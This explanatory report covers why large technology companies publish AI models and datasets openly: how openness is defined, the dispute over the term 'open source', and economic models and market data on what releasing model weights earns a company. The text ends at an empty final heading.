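# Why big technology companies release datasets and AI models openly, and what it does to research

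## What companies release, and on what terms

Large technology companies publish some of the datasets and artificial intelligence (AI) models they build, and anyone may download them for free. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia have all done this with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Much academic research now uses these datasets and models. Computer scientists test new methods on them, and social scientists use them to sort large bodies of text. Some companies also let researchers study platform data, the records of what people post, see and do on a company's service.

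Datasets and models are expensive to make, so giving them away can seem odd. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk. Other companies do give models away, but their terms differ so much that researchers can learn little from the word "open" alone about what they can do with a release.

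### Language models and their weights

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It then adds one of the likelier tokens to the passage and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation is a long series of multiplications and additions that uses numbers the model learned in training, called weights or, often among engineers, parameters.

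Training sets a model's weights, which usually start as random numbers. Developers run the model over a huge body of text and compare each prediction with the token that actually comes next. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. After each batch, the training software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. The finished weights are ordinary files, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

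Most people never have a copy of a model's weights. They use the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a company's servers and get answers or data back. A model that outsiders can reach only in these ways is called a closed model. The company keeps the weights, charges for use, and can change or replace the model behind the interface.

People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to suit a task. The result is a new model, called a derivative, which they can publish. They can examine the numbers inside the downloaded model as it runs, run the identical version again years later, and process confidential interviews without sending them to a company.

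CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted what researchers do with language models into eight kinds of use. Five of them are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals mostly need the weights too, because the APIs that support them do so only in a limited form. Only prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, works equally well without the weights. CSET drew on more than 250 papers chosen because they needed weights, and on more than 130 that used closed models. Its counts therefore show what weights make possible, but they are weak evidence of how often researchers need them. Closed models also have advantages, since the strongest models tend to be closed and researchers can use an API without running any hardware themselves.

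### Degrees of openness

A developer who publishes a model decides separately whether to release each of its parts. The code that runs the model usually comes with the weights. The developer may also release the code that filtered the data and trained the model, the training data itself, documentation, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The developer also chooses a licence, the legal text that sets out what users may do with the released parts.

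The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed in Paris in May on a non-binding document that names the common combinations. The table lists the document's four labels, with access through an API added at the top.

| Degree of openness | Weights | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access only | Kept by the company | Terms of service | Kept | Kept |
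| "Weights Available" | Published | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country | Optional | Optional |
| "Open Weights" | Published | Open-source | Optional | Optional |
| "Open Source AI" | Published | Open-source | Published | Published, or described in detail where sharing is legally or technically impossible |
| "Open Source AI with Open Data" | Published | Open-source | Published | Published in full |

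Many writers do not separate "Weights Available" from "Open Weights" and call any model open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whatever its developer discloses about training data or code. An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with weights, code, enough information about the training data to study and rebuild the model, and a licence to use, change and share it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes two other scales, a six-step gradient by the researcher Irene Solaiman and the three-class Model Openness Framework.

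Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current closed model that outside developers reach through an API. The Chinese company Moonshot AI first offered its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, then put the weights online in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At roughly 2.8 terabytes, assuming one byte per parameter, it is far too large for an ordinary computer to run. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the company's own licence. RedMonk describes the licence of the preceding model, Kimi K3, as more restrictive than earlier ones. If the new licence keeps those limits, the G7 label would be "Weights Available".

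Olmicro, which the non-profit institute Ai2 published on 30 November 2026, is an example of an open-source release. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models, released with their training data, training code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which let a researcher find the point in training at which an ability appeared. The largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. For now, a researcher who wants a model's full history therefore has to work with a much smaller model.

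According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), companies tend to hold back the weights of their best models. They release the weights after a delay or publish an earlier or lighter version instead, and few supply full training data.

It is unclear whether open-source software licences work for AI models, because they rely on copyright and the law has not settled whether copyright covers a model's learned numbers. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has written a single licence, OpenMDW, to cover all the parts of a model. In August 2026 it asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence (Dolan, *For Approval*, 2026).

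### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. The definition requires a program to come with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit, in the form they would prefer for making changes. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so the Initiative had to decide what the preferred form for changing a model is. It published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024.

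Under the definition, the Open Source Initiative counts an AI system as open source if people may use it for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer must publish the parameters and the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system. The developer must also give enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Full publication of the data is not a condition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes:

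- Data that anyone may copy and pass on, which the developer must share.
- Data that the public can inspect for as long as it stays online, which the developer must list with its location.
- Data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee, which the developer must also list with its source.
- Data that the developer cannot share, such as medical records, which the developer must describe in detail.

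While drafting the definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, failed because they lacked required parts or carried incompatible terms. Of the five that passed, only T5 came from a large technology company. The Initiative treats these results as a learning exercise, not certification.

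Critics use the term "openwashing" for presenting something as open, for the sake of reputation or legal advantage, while withholding most of what openness would involve. European Union law lightens some duties for open-source models, so the label can be worth money. The usual example is Llama, which Meta has long called open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Llama has restrictive licence conditions and comes without training code. The Llama 2 licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

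Meta responded to the Open Source Initiative's new definition by saying that no single definition of open-source AI existed, and that definitions made for software did not fit models this complex. There is a practical case for using the term more loosely. Most people who adapt a model fine-tune the finished weights, which requires neither the original data nor the training code. The Initiative concedes part of this in its own answers, which say that training data is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify a trained model. Companies that train on copyrighted or private text also often have no right to share it.

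Others find the Open Source Initiative's definition too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, security expert Bruce Schneier argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because the model is programmed through its data, and that a definition allowing secret data makes no sense. He suspects that industry has captured the Initiative. The Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields such as medicine. The G7 ministers, whom it advised, set a slightly stricter rule. Their "Open Source AI" label excuses a developer from publishing data only where publication is legally or technically impossible (Open Source Initiative, 2026).

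Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting to do different things with a model. Weights are enough for someone who wants to adapt it to a new task, but a scientist who wants to know why it behaves as it does, or whether the questions in a test were in its training text, needs the data or a very good description of it. The strict definition therefore makes a distinction that matters for research, whatever the companies' motives.

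### Three ways to release data

Companies release datasets in three main ways, and each leaves the company with a different amount of control.

The simplest release is a file that anyone can copy. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 customers and offered a million dollars to whoever could improve its rating predictions by ten per cent. Anyone could download the file and check a rival's result on the same data.

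An API for data works like an API for models. A researcher's program asks the company's servers for, say, all public posts containing a certain word, and receives what the company is willing to send. The company sets the price, the daily limit and the fields included. The same request sent a year later can return different results, because users have deleted posts or the company has changed the service.

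Companies can share sensitive records through a secure room, which today is usually a remote computer. Researchers apply with a described project. Once approved, they analyse the data on a machine that the company or a university controls, and take out only results that pass a check. Statistical offices have long handled tax and health records like this, and Meta's Content Library, a collection of posts from its platforms, works largely along the same lines. Researchers can then use data that nobody could responsibly publish as a file, but a reader who doubts a finding has to win approval before rerunning the analysis.

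### What a company can take back

Once a company publishes a file, it has no practical way to recall the copies other people make. In August 2006, the research arm of AOL, an internet provider, posted about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Journalists soon identified one of the users from her searches. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it, and copies still circulate. Model weights can't be recalled either, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people who have them can use fine-tuning to get around the developer's safeguards. A company that regrets a release can still delete its own copy and change the terms of the next version.

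A provider can raise the price of a service, limit what it returns or shut it down at any time. Twitter, for example, ended free access to its data API in 2023. Model providers usually give notice, called a deprecation, before they shut down a particular version. After the shutdown, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on that version.

Researchers who use a model through a company's service can lose access or face a new price overnight. Those who download a model avoid this, but their copy stays as it was on the day of release while language, competing models and research questions move on. No general rule obliges the company to publish a successor. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights in 2025, while Meta has moved from open towards closed releases with its main models. Researchers who download models therefore still depend on the company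 for updates, though the effects appear gradually as the model ages.

### From company datasets to open-weight models

- **2006.** Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, which researchers used to build language models. The Netflix ratings and the AOL search logs date from the same year.
- **2012–2014.** The weights of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from the University of Toronto, became available for download. A public collection of models, the Caffe Model Zoo, followed in 2014.
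- **2018.** OpenAI published GPT-1 with its weights in June. In the autumn Google released the code and weights of BERT, a model for analysing text, and it became a standard tool for academics who study language.
- **2019.** OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full model, citing the risk of misuse. It published the weights nine months later. It never published the training data.
- **2020.** OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service.
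- **2023.** Meta made Llama 2 available for download under its own licence.
- **December 2024.** The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong model. About a month later, by RedMonk's account, investors briefly cut the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia by more than half a trillion dollars.
- **August 2025.** OpenAI released gpt-oss, a lighter open-weight model, under a standard open-source licence.
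- **July to November 2026.** Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Ai2 released Olmicro.

Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracked in 2026, 51 per cent were open in some form. With rare exceptions, the largest and strongest open models came from China, while American companies mostly released smaller ones that run on local hardware. Chinese developers typically released the weights within 10 to 14 days of announcing a model, while American developers often took a hundred days or more, if they released them at all. In the early years, delays came mostly from safety reviews, but RedMonk now attributes them largely to commercial motives.

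## Economic models of why a company gives a model away

The standard economic explanation for why a profit-seeking company gives a product away is that people who use it buy something else from the company. Economists developed this explanation for software around 2000 and have since applied it to AI, often in the form of a game. A game is a mathematical description of a few players, the choices open to each, and what each earns from every combination of choices. The economist works out what the players would do if each wanted to earn as much as possible. Economists can use a game to show that a motive is strong enough to explain a release, and under what conditions, but they need company records or market data to find out whether a particular company acted on that motive.

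### Giving one product away to sell another

Two products are complements when people want more of one as the other gets cheaper. For example, people buy more ink when printers get cheaper. In AI the free product is the model's weights, and the complement is often cloud computing, since anyone who downloads a large model needs powerful computers to run it.

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, explained that companies supported free software such as the operating system Linux because it helped them sell other products. Red Hat sold support services for Linux, so it earned more when more people used Linux. The chipmaker Intel would also profit if Linux replaced Windows, which costs money, on personal computers. But other companies would share the benefit of any improvements to Linux that Red Hat or Intel paid for, so each had a reason to spend little and leave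 the work to others. Lerner and Tirole expected such support to stay limited unless the companies formed a consortium.

A company can also release its own code. Hewlett-Packard released one of its programming tools to help volunteers make Linux run on its computers, and could then sell consulting services to the people who used it. According to Lerner and Tirole, a release like this is profitable if the company gains more profit on the complementary product or service than it loses on the released product. The incentive is therefore strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the released product's market, or so far behind the leader that it is about to drop out. The economists Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes later reached a similar result with a formal model of software companies. In their model, opening part of a product creates a free competitor to it, and companies with low-quality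 products are generally more willing to do so.

Outsiders also have to trust the company. When Netscape released part of its web browser's code as Mozilla in 1998, outside programmers posted only about two dozen contributions in the first year. The code was hard to work on in separate pieces, and Netscape had proposed a licence that let it use outsiders' improvements in a product it sold. A company that publishes a model's weights can make a firmer promise to keep them available, because it can't recall the copies, but the promise covers only that version.

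### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company has a closed model with 100 customers (n_c) and makes a margin of 10 on each customer's access (m). Of these customers, 60 per cent (s_c) also pay the company to host the applications they build, and each of them brings in another 20 (h). The company earns

n_c(m + s_c·h) = 100 × (10 + 0.6 × 20) = 2,200.

If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer charge for access. Suppose the number of users rises to 400 (n_o) and 30 per cent of them (s_o) buy the company's hosting. It then earns

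n_o·s_o·h = 400 × 0.3 × 20 = 2,400.

Opening the model costs the company 1,000 in access margin, but it raises the number of hosting customers from 60 to 120, which brings in an extra 1,200. The company gains 200 overall, so the release meets Lerner and Tirole's test.

The company can lose this gain because other cloud companies can also download the weights and sell hosting for the same model. If they cut its share of users from 30 to 25 per cent, it keeps 100 hosting customers and earns 2,000, less than it would from the closed model. Releasing the model and keeping it closed are equally profitable at a share of 27.5 per cent.

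The example also shows why a company that has fallen behind is more willing to open its model. If competition pushes the access margin down from 10 to 5, the closed model earns only 1,700, and opening is more profitable even with a hosting share of 25 per cent. If the model is good enough that customers will pay a margin of 20, the closed model earns 3,200, and the company would need 40 per cent of the open model's users to buy its hosting before a release paid off. The cost of training the model does not affect the choice, because the company has already spent the money.

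### Who owns the complements

Leisten's working paper *Open (?) AI* (2025) sets out the argument for AI models. As Jamison and Yu describe it in *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), a company with a closed model sells access to the model and its applications, while a company with an open model gives the model away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large businesses. Opening the model is more profitable when that service earns enough and outside developers build applications that increase demand for the service. In the worked example, this means that the margin h has to be high and outside developers have to bring in many of the extra users.

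The example takes the company's share of the hosting business as given. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) discuss what lets a company keep such a share. They use a framework from the economist David Teece, who asked in 1986 why innovators often fail to profit from their own inventions. One part of Teece's answer is appropriability, or how well a company can stop others from using the knowledge behind its product. The other is complementary assets, the equipment and skills needed to turn that knowledge into a business.

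In their view, neither patents nor secrecy will keep competitors away from AI models for long. Some engineers inside the industry agreed. In an internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023, the writer argued that open-source developers would overtake both Google and OpenAI because fine-tuning was becoming so cheap. Azoulay and colleagues expect large companies to stay dominant anyway, because they control six complementary assets:

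- computing power
- the ability to run models for many users at once
- safety and governance procedures
- the development of benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do
- large amounts of training data that are not public
- the information that a model's own users generate, which helps to improve it

A company that controls these assets can let others copy its model and still profit. Open models therefore don't necessarily make the market more competitive. Azoulay told MIT Sloan it was a myth that they would lead to "an entrepreneurial free-for-all". He and his co-authors expect most newcomers to build applications on top of the large companies' models.

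Azoulay and colleagues did see one route to a thriving open ecosystem. A single "rogue" technology giant might publish its models to hurt the other giants, improve its products in neighbouring markets, attract scarce researchers or influence industry standards. They had Meta in mind and doubted, rightly, that its commitment would last. Their forecast that newcomers would build on other companies' models has held up less well, since many of the strongest open-weight models now come from young Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

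*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) supports their emphasis on complementary assets. It compares how share prices moved after the releases of DeepSeek R1 and, eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The market moved by almost the same amount each time, but different shares accounted for the movement. The paper advises investors to look at who owns the complements and pay less attention to model rankings, which change every few weeks. Two episodes are too few to settle the question.

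### Openness when customers learn

The accounts so far treat opening as a yes-or-no decision at one moment. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat it as a matter of degree and add time, because what a developer publishes today can help a rival tomorrow. In their version of November 2026 the game has four players:

- A developer, which already sells access to a model.
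- A customer, which is a company that builds an application on the model, such as a coding assistant.
- A rival developer, whose model becomes available in the second of two periods.
- The people who use the customer's application.

The developer sets a fee, w, for each unit of use, and a level of openness, η. Openness is a single number that covers everything that makes the model cheaper to adapt, including documentation, tools, downloadable weights and licence terms. A closed model with good documentation therefore counts as partly open.

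In the first period the developer chooses a high or a low fee and a level of openness. The customer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. Xu and colleagues choose their units so that the quality of the application and the amount people use it also equal Q. The customer earns θ per unit of use, pays the fee w, and spends cQ²/(1 + η) on adaptation, where c sets how expensive adaptation is. Its profit is highest at

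Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.

The customer therefore does more adaptation when the model is more open or the fee is lower.

In the second period the rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the customer chooses between the two. Its staff have by now learned where the first model fails and how to test and adapt it. This experience divides the cost of adapting that model again by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of learning. The developer's earlier openness, however, has made the rival's model cheaper to adapt as well, since tools published for one model often work with another. This divides the cost of switching by 1 + η. Both developers now open their models fully, because no third period follows in which openness could hurt them, and the developer matches the rival's low fee. Everything else cancels out, and the customer stays if

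kQ ≥ η.

At a given fee, extra openness brings the developer more use and more revenue until it reaches the point at which the customer would leave. The developer therefore has only three strategies to compare:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, open fully, and let the customer go in the second period.
- Defend: charge the high fee, and open only as far as the customer will still stay.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the customer adapts and learns more, and open further than under Defend without losing it.

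Xu and colleagues illustrate the game with θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. The table shows the developer's profit over both periods, calculated from their formulas with these values.

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Most profitable | Openness in period one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.81 | 7.31 | 5.94 | Harvest | 1.50 |
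| 0.21 | 7.81 | 8.05 | 7.46 | Defend | 0.36 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | Dominate | 1.41 |

When learning is weak, the developer could keep the customer only by publishing very little, which would cost too much revenue in the first period. It therefore opens fully and earns what it can while it has no competitor. Once k passes about 0.19, the second period's revenue is worth protecting, and the developer cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.3. As learning gets stronger, the customer becomes harder to lure away, so the developer can publish a little more. When k reaches about 0.24, switching to the low fee becomes more profitable. The customer then does so much adaptation that it stays even though the developer publishes a lot, and openness jumps to about 1.1.

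As a result, a developer may open its model because it expects to lose its customers or because it is confident of keeping them. Outsiders can't tell which from the release alone. The fee is a better clue, since it is high when the developer expects to lose customers and low when it is confident of keeping them.

Many large technology companies also own applications that use their models. In another version of the game, the developer and the customer merge. The merged company has no customer to lose, so it opens its model fully in both periods. This result depends heavily on the rule that the company must use its own model, even if a better one is available elsewhere.

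### When a law requires full openness

Xu and colleagues find that a law requiring full openness can leave society as a whole worse off, an outcome they call the openness trap. They measure welfare as the sum of the developers' profits, the customer's profit and the benefit to users.

If the model is fully open, the developer can't keep the customer in the second period, so it has no reason to attract the customer with a low fee. A developer that would have chosen Dominate switches to Harvest and raises its fee. With the values above and k = 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the customer's adaptation effort in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1 even though the model is more open. Welfare drops by about 13 in the first period. It rises by about 8 in the second, because the customer can adapt the rival's model with little effort. Total welfare falls from about 159 to 154.

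In this illustration, the law lowers total welfare only when k is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the game allows. At k = 0.25 the developer also chooses Dominate, but the law raises total welfare from about 145 to 154. The law always raises welfare if the developer would have chosen Defend, and changes nothing if it would have chosen Harvest.

The trap can also disappear when Xu and colleagues change their assumptions. In the basic game, everything the customer learns from using the developer's model is useless with the rival's. If some of that experience carries over, the customer can switch more easily. If enough of it carries over, a low fee no longer keeps the customer from leaving, so the developer stops using the Dominate strategy. A law then can't take away the low fee, because the developer wouldn't have offered it anyway. Teams that adapt language models probably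 carry over much of their experience. They can reuse test questions, cleaned data and much of their general skill with a new model, though they may have to rewrite their prompts.

Adding computing costs has a similar effect. With the high fee slightly lower, at 2.25, and k = 0.26, the law lowers welfare if computing is free to the customer but raises it if computing costs the customer 0.25 per unit of use, or 5 per cent of its revenue. The trap therefore suggests that developers may raise their prices in response to a disclosure rule, but it is weak grounds for expecting such rules to do harm overall.

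Xu and colleagues find a related problem with subsidies. If a government pays part of the customer's fee, a developer that would have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend. It then publishes less and raises the fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before.

### How a legal definition of "open source" changes releases

Governments have mostly not required openness. The European Union's AI Act instead exempts open-source models from some duties, so which models benefit depends on how open a model must be to qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines where to set that requirement. In the model, a regulator sets a threshold, T, on a scale of openness from 0 to 1, and a penalty, p, for models that fall below it. The penalty represents the cost of the duties that open models avoid.

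The players are a generalist, which has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which fine-tunes it for a particular field. They first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper and moves the cost of running the model from the generalist to the specialist. It also stops the generalist from charging for use but improves its reputation.

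Without regulation, generalists in this game tend to keep strong models closed and to open weaker ones at least partly, because a weak model earns little until a specialist improves it. This agrees with what Lerner and Tirole expected of companies that have fallen behind. Qiu and colleagues compare the result with 15 real models and find that those that score higher in a public ranking tend to have more closed components. The evidence is rough, because newer models have long overtaken these, and a second dataset in the paper lists Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as closed, although both companies published the weights.

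With regulation, the generalist opens its model up to the threshold only if the penalty is large enough:

p > T(δA + a − εA − cA).

Here a is the model's performance before fine-tuning and A is its performance afterwards. Per unit of performance, δ is the generalist's agreed share of revenue, ε is its gain in reputation, and c is the cost of running the model. The bracket is the revenue the generalist would give up plus the cost of preparing a release, minus the gain in reputation and the saving on running costs. If the penalty is smaller, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, it withdraws the model from the market.

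A moderate openness rule can benefit both companies when the model is weak. In one example, the model starts with a performance of 0.1. Without regulation, the generalist keeps it closed, the specialist barely improves it, and each earns about 0.048. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens the model to 0.6 and performance rises to 0.27. The generalist then earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

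The companies can't reach this outcome by themselves, because they agree on the revenue split before the generalist decides how open to be. To make opening the model worthwhile for the generalist, the specialist has to accept a split that favours the generalist. Once the generalist has that split, it could close the model and earn about 0.092. The penalty cuts this to about 0.042, which is less than the generalist earns by opening, so the specialist can rely on it to open the model.

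For a strong model, the rule can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist. The penalty needed to change the generalist's decision grows roughly in proportion to the model's performance, so Qiu and colleagues suggest that regulators scale penalties to a model's performance or running costs.

The result matters for the dispute over whether an open-source model must come with information about its training data. In this game, a company that opens its model because of the rule opens it only as far as the rule requires. If publishing the weights is enough, the company gains nothing by adding data. If the law also requires the data, a company with a weak model may publish both, while one with a strong model may keep everything closed. A strict definition could therefore give researchers weak models that are more fully open, but fewer strong open models. However, the game has only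 one generalist and leaves out the complement argument, since an open model brings its maker reputation but no income from hosting. A company that sells hosting would need less incentive from the rule to open its model.

### How well the assumptions hold

In the worked example, opening the model quadruples the number of users, but evidence on how developers choose models suggests that a low price alone may not attract that many. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) describes a working paper by Nagle and Daniel Yue. According to ITPro, they found that open models cost up to 84 per cent less to operate, yet developers typically chose closed ones even when an open model was both better and cheaper. If opening the model in the example only doubled the number of users, the company would earn 1,200, little more than half of what it earns from the closed model.

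The study of share prices suggests that switching is costly, because users keep paying several times as much for closed models as for open ones. Some businesses also want a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong, which a downloaded file doesn't provide. A company that sells hosting and support for its own open model can be that supplier, which strengthens the complement argument. But customers' reluctance to switch also protects companies with closed models, which weakens their reason to open them.

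Xu and colleagues leave out the danger that rival hosts pose in the worked example. The fee in their game is for the developer's own service, and they assume that the customer doesn't run the model itself or buy hosting elsewhere. Their main illustration is Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges to run them on its cloud. For downloadable models, this assumption makes the Harvest strategy hard to believe, because customers facing a high fee could take the same model to a cheaper host. The game fits better where openness means documentation and tools for a service that only the developer sells.

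The results depend on how strong learning is in practice, which nobody has measured. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomly assign teams different amounts of practice with one model. Each team would then adapt either that model or a rival's to the same standard. The saving on the familiar model would show how strong learning is, and the saving on the rival's how much experience carries over. For now they rely on surveys. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey and two foundations, 60 per cent of technology decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI, and 48 per cent of respondents preferred proprietary tools because they could get results sooner.

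All these games also simplify the developer's motives. Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are equally capable, but other research that Jamison and Yu cite finds that companies have less reason to open a model as it approaches the best available. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of opening a model cover less than half of the cost, which suggests that companies do it mainly for long-term gains.

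### Where academic researchers come in

None of these games includes a university; the players who adapt the models are all businesses. The developer gains when those businesses pay for a service, share revenue or become less likely to switch to a competitor. In the worked example, a researcher who runs the downloaded weights on a university's computers adds nothing to the developer's income. Fifty such researchers would raise the number of users from 400 to 450 and leave profit at 2,400.

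Researchers can still matter to a company in ways that economists mention only in passing. Lerner and Tirole describe an "alumni effect", in which schools and universities teach with free code, so programmers already know it when they start work. Similarly, a student who learns to fine-tune one company's model may later choose it for an employer. In the game by Qiu and colleagues, academic praise would be part of the company's gain in reputation. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that openness helps a company hire AI researchers and influence the standards others follow. These benefits are hard to measure, and none of these economists tries to estimate what academic use is worth to a company.

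If academic use is a by-product, companies have little reason to shape releases around it. Businesses that adapt a model want weights, tools, good documentation and a licence that allows commercial use, and researchers benefit from all of these. Few paying customers ask for the training data and checkpoints that some scientists also need, and publishing them takes work and may help rivals. A company that earns money from hosting also has good reason to move its customers to a newer model, and in these games it has no reason to keep an old version running so that researchers can repeat an experiment.

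## What market data say openness pays

Companies rarely disclose what a published model earns them, so economists estimate it from public data: how many people build on a model, how much text it processes and what its users pay. The most detailed attempt is an April 2026 working paper by Jamison and Yu, which followed 95 downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) between July 2023 and October 2025.

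Jamison and Yu measured adoption by counting how many derivatives of each model appeared each month on Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models. Matching these counts with test scores and prices gave them 475 observations, each covering one model in one month. The median count was 8 derivatives and the highest was 534.

### Scoring how open a model is

No standard measure of openness existed, so Jamison and Yu read each model's documentation and scored six features as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their openness index is the unweighted average of the six scores. The table shows what earns a full or half score, with an invented model's scores as an example.

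| Feature | Full score (1) | Half score (0.5) | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | – | 1 |
| Licence | Standard open-source licence | Company's own licence, with limits on use | 0.5 |
| Training data | Detailed account of the mix of sources | Broad categories and amounts only | 0 |
| Architecture | Full technical report | Basic specifications | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning | Standard methods work on modest hardware, with instructions | Only lighter methods work, or instructions are limited | 1 |
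| Running the model | Common software supports it | Needs special software or extreme hardware | 1 |

The invented model's developer discloses nothing useful about the training data, so that feature scores 0. The index is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.67.

All 95 models score 1 for weights, so only the other five features separate them. Training data counts for a sixth of the total, so a company can keep its data entirely secret and still score 0.83. A scientist who needs to know what data a model was trained on would rank the models differently.

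The scores that Jamison and Yu print for ten example models also contain errors. Mistral Large's six scores average 0.33, but its printed index is 0.416. Llama 3.2 gets full marks for its licence, although their rules give Meta's Llama licences half marks. Some of the other 85 models probably have similar errors.

### More openness, more derivatives, up to a point

Jamison and Yu then estimated how adoption varies with openness. They allowed for price, for lasting differences between owners and for changes that affect every model in a given month. Their measure of quality is a score between 0 and 1 from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The estimated effect of openness on adoption is

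6.453 − 14.923 × quality.

At the median quality of 0.169, the index's effect on derivatives is 3.9 on a logarithmic scale. If a company replaces its own restrictive licence with a standard open-source one, the licence score rises from 0.5 to 1 and the index rises by 0.083. Multiplying 3.9 by 0.083 gives 0.33, which corresponds to about 39 per cent more derivatives.

The effect shrinks as quality rises and turns negative above a quality of about 0.43. For the best model in the data, with a quality of 0.575, the same change of licence is associated with about 16 per cent fewer derivatives. Jamison and Yu suggest that this is because many people can fine-tune a small, weaker model on their own machines, but fine-tuning a strong model usually requires rented computers, so a freer licence helps fewer people.

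Hardware may also explain part of the benefit credited to openness. Small models attract derivatives because altering them takes less computing power, and companies often publish them on easier terms. In the printed examples, Mistral's and Qwen's small models both score higher for openness than their large ones. The adoption equation has no term for model size.

In the same estimates, a better test score goes with fewer derivatives for any model with an openness index above about 0.74. More than half of the observations are above that level. Developers are unlikely to prefer worse models, so the equation probably reflects the effect of model size here too.

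### Why short-run gains fall short of the cost

Jamison and Yu infer profit from adoption by assuming that each company chooses the most profitable degree of openness. At that point, a little more openness would cost the company exactly as much as it would bring in. In the short run, openness brings in money because more developers adopt the model and some of them buy a complementary product, such as hosting. In the long run, it also brings in money because the company learns from what those developers do with the model and builds a better successor, which attracts more developers.

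The estimate of this learning, or spillover, comes from 62 pairs of successive models by the same owner. Models with 100 more downstream developers had successors that scored about 0.05 higher. That is a large difference compared with the median model's score of 0.169, but the average model in this part of the data had only about 24 such developers, which corresponds to a gain of 0.012.

The cost of openness consists mainly of the sales a company gives up and the help it gives its rivals. Outsiders can't observe either, so Jamison and Yu inferred the cost in two steps:

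1. They assumed that each extra adopter is worth 2.5 units to the company at once, and ignored the long run. They then looked for the cost curve that would have led companies to choose the openness they actually chose.
2. They kept that cost curve and estimated afresh how much of the cost the short-run and long-run gains each cover.

Short-run gains came to less than half the cost. If the successor model is of average quality, the published estimates put the long-run gain at roughly four to seven times the short-run gain, depending on how heavily the company discounts future gains. Jamison and Yu conclude that companies open their models mainly as an investment in later ones.

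They also estimated the short-run gain separately for four owners. Only the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen was clearly above zero, which fits the complement argument, since Alibaba also sells hosting for the models. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### The frontier argument

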